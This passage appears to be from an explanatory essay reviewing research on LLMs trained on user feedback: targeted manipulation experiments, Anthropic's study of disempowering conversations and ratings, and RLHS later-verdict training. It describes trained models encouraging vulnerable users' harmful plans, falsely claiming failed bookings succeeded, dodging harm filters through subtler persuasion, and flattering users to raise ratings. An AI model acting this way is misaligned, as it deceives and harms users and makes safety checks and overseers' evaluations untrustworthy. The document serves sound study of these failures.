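Six months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far training on approval could go wrong. The researchers used a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both with KTO. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

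| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for something harmful, such as gambling or drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking | Asks for a booking that always fails, but can't see the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
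| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. That is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer hard truths, so the researchers split the simulated therapy users into two groups. As its memory, the model received notes about each user that described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else proper advice.

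In another version, the notes didn't mention gullibility, but the vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use that difference instead. When the two groups were equally large and opened their conversations identically, the model could distinguish them only by what they said later. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

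The rarer vulnerable users are, the clearer the cue has to be. Suppose a harmful answer gains one point of reward with a vulnerable user and loses one with anyone else. Giving that answer raises the expected reward only if the user is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, there are 49 others for each of them, so the cue must be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest. The notes in the experiment were easily clear enough, but cues in real conversations might not be. In a blog post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of vulnerable users in the training data probably matters more than their share, because the model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern.

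Targeted harm would also be hard to notice in an A/B test. If a new version raised approval among the vulnerable 2% of users from 50% to 90% and changed nothing for anyone else, overall approval would rise by 0.8 percentage points, and the new version would look slightly better. GPT-4o's flattery was at least widespread enough for some OpenAI staff to sense it.

### Defences that failed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. When 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original, because the test questions contained no sign of a vulnerable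 user.

They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples. These filters often helped, but none worked reliably across the four settings.

In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. Among the conversations that passed, slightly indulgent answers got better ratings than firm ones. Training on them made the model more indulgent, and the next round started from that model. By the end, the filter rejected almost all the therapy conversations.

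In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned instead to ask users whether they really wanted to make the trip. The filter didn't block this, although, according to its instructions, users couldn't see the error and hiding it was deceptive.

Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers asked the trained therapy model to write out its reasons before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

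These experiments show that the reward can teach a model to manipulate people, but not how often this would happen with real users. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and made the booking tool fail every time. In the advice setting, simulated users who took up the harmful habit had a good experience, which raised their later ratings. A language model playing a gullible user may also rate answers more consistently than a real one would. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users who behave this way would be enough. This is plausible, but it depends on whether the model can identify them.

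### Ratings of real conversations

Anthropic has since examined how people rate real conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users by giving them false beliefs, making moral judgments for them, or taking over personal decisions and actions. In one example of the last kind, users had Claude write their messages to romantic partners and sent them unchanged.

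Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To find out whether users approved, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 classify a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than rated interactions overall.

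When there were signs that the harm had actually happened, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average. Most of them still expressed those beliefs, so they had no reason to complain. But ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgments in ways that didn't fit their own values. The classifier often identified these cases by expressions of regret such as "it wasn't me", so low ratings were to be expected.

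The comparison doesn't show that users gave better ratings because of the risky answers. People who confide in Claude may rate it more generously whatever it tells them, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. The pattern did hold across different subjects. The ratings also came from people who chose to give them, and someone who felt regret a week later may never have returned to the conversation.

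Sharma and colleagues tested whether a conventional reward model also favors disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers that scored highest on a model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This selection did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Training with such a reward model would therefore not push an assistant strongly toward these answers, as training on raw thumbs ratings might, but it wouldn't make them much less common either. The classifier labeled disempowering answers inconsistently, so the test could have missed a small effect.

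Experiments provide better evidence that agreement itself increases approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a problem with a sycophantic model trusted its abilities 8% more and its morals 9% more than people who talked to a less agreeable one. The study also found that sycophantic answers could worsen people's judgment.

### Asking for the verdict later

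If approval comes too early, a developer could wait until users know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why this changes what training rewards. In simplified form, the two verdicts are

immediate verdict = Σ_s b(s | answer) × U(s)

later verdict = Σ_s P(s | action) × U(s).

Here s is a possible outcome and U(s) is its value to the user. The user's immediate verdict depends on b, what they expect after reading the answer, and their later verdict depends on P, what tends to happen when they act on it. The answer itself can raise the user's expectations.

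Suppose that a good loaf is worth 1 to the woman in the bread example and a bad one −1. An assistant that writes "180°C will be perfect!" leaves her 95% sure of a good loaf, when the real chance is 20%. Her immediate verdict is 0.90, but her later one averages −0.60. A better answer, "Use 220°C, but check early, because ovens vary," leaves her 80% sure, when the real chance is 85%. Her immediate verdict is then 0.60, and her later one averages 0.70. Training on immediate verdicts therefore favours the wrong answer, unlike training on later ones.

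Liang and colleagues tested this with two chatbots that helped customers choose products. One was trained on simulated customers' verdicts from straight after the conversation, and the other on verdicts they gave after finding out more about what they had bought. The researchers then gave 200 people a shopping task, such as finding a television with 8K resolution, and assigned half to each chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product.

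| Result with real participants | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained on later verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Real benefit of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The two chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, so honesty lost the second chatbot very little approval. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. For the first chatbot, the researchers found no significant correlation between the immediate rating and the real benefit.

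Later verdicts were easy to collect here because a single fact settled whether the purchase was good, and participants learned it within minutes. Waiting for real outcomes would often take too long, so Liang and colleagues simulated them in training. They argue that errors in the simulation don't give the chatbot a reason to deceive, as long as its answers can't influence the simulation. But a simulation can only correct mistakes that the simulator can detect. The first chatbot misrepresented product details that it had. If a chatbot instead wrongly treated 180°C as suitable for an oven without a fan, and the simulator made the same error, the simulator would predict a good loaf and reward the mistake.

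Some effects are hard for users to detect even afterwards. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had Americans discuss personal problems with an AI in 12 sessions over three weeks. Participants with a sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than those with a neutral version. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were slightly less satisfied with those interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). This measure was exploratory. If the difference is real, no participant could have reported it when rating the AI later, because researchers could see it only by comparing the two groups.

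For the same reason, OpenAI's plan to emphasise long-term satisfaction would only partly solve the problem. It would penalise advice that users came to regret, but not responses that left them with a false belief they never discovered.

### Whether users are the best judges

There is considerable merit to the objection that users know their own interests better than a company does, and that a developer who overrules their approval is being paternalistic. Sharma and colleagues think each person must discover their own values, and they warn that an AI that substitutes its values for a person's can disempower them even when it is well-intentioned. They also note that deferring to someone else isn't necessarily harmful. Users also helped expose the GPT-4o problem, since OpenAI was monitoring their feedback when it decided to act and later thanked those who had spoken up.

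The reply is most convincing for taste and tone, because no outside expert can show that someone is wrong to find a cheerful answer pleasant. But training a single model on everyone's approval still imposes the majority's taste on the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A model trained on the majority's choice would flatter the other 45.4% too. OpenAI's plan to let users choose between personalities would avoid this, but it wouldn't protect people who choose flattery and are worse off for it.

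The reply is much weaker when users can't check the facts. The simulated customers in the booking experiment knew what they wanted but couldn't see that the booking had failed, and the shoppers couldn't see the product details. Their approval measured how well the chatbot had convinced them. Trusting a user's judgment also doesn't address the effects on other people, as when users praise a model for a jailbroken answer.

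Personal plans involve both kinds of judgment. A user may ask about risking his savings on a café. The decision is his, and he knows best how much he wants to run one. But he can't tell from the conversation whether the assistant's sales forecast is realistic, and he may press thumbs-up a year before he finds out.
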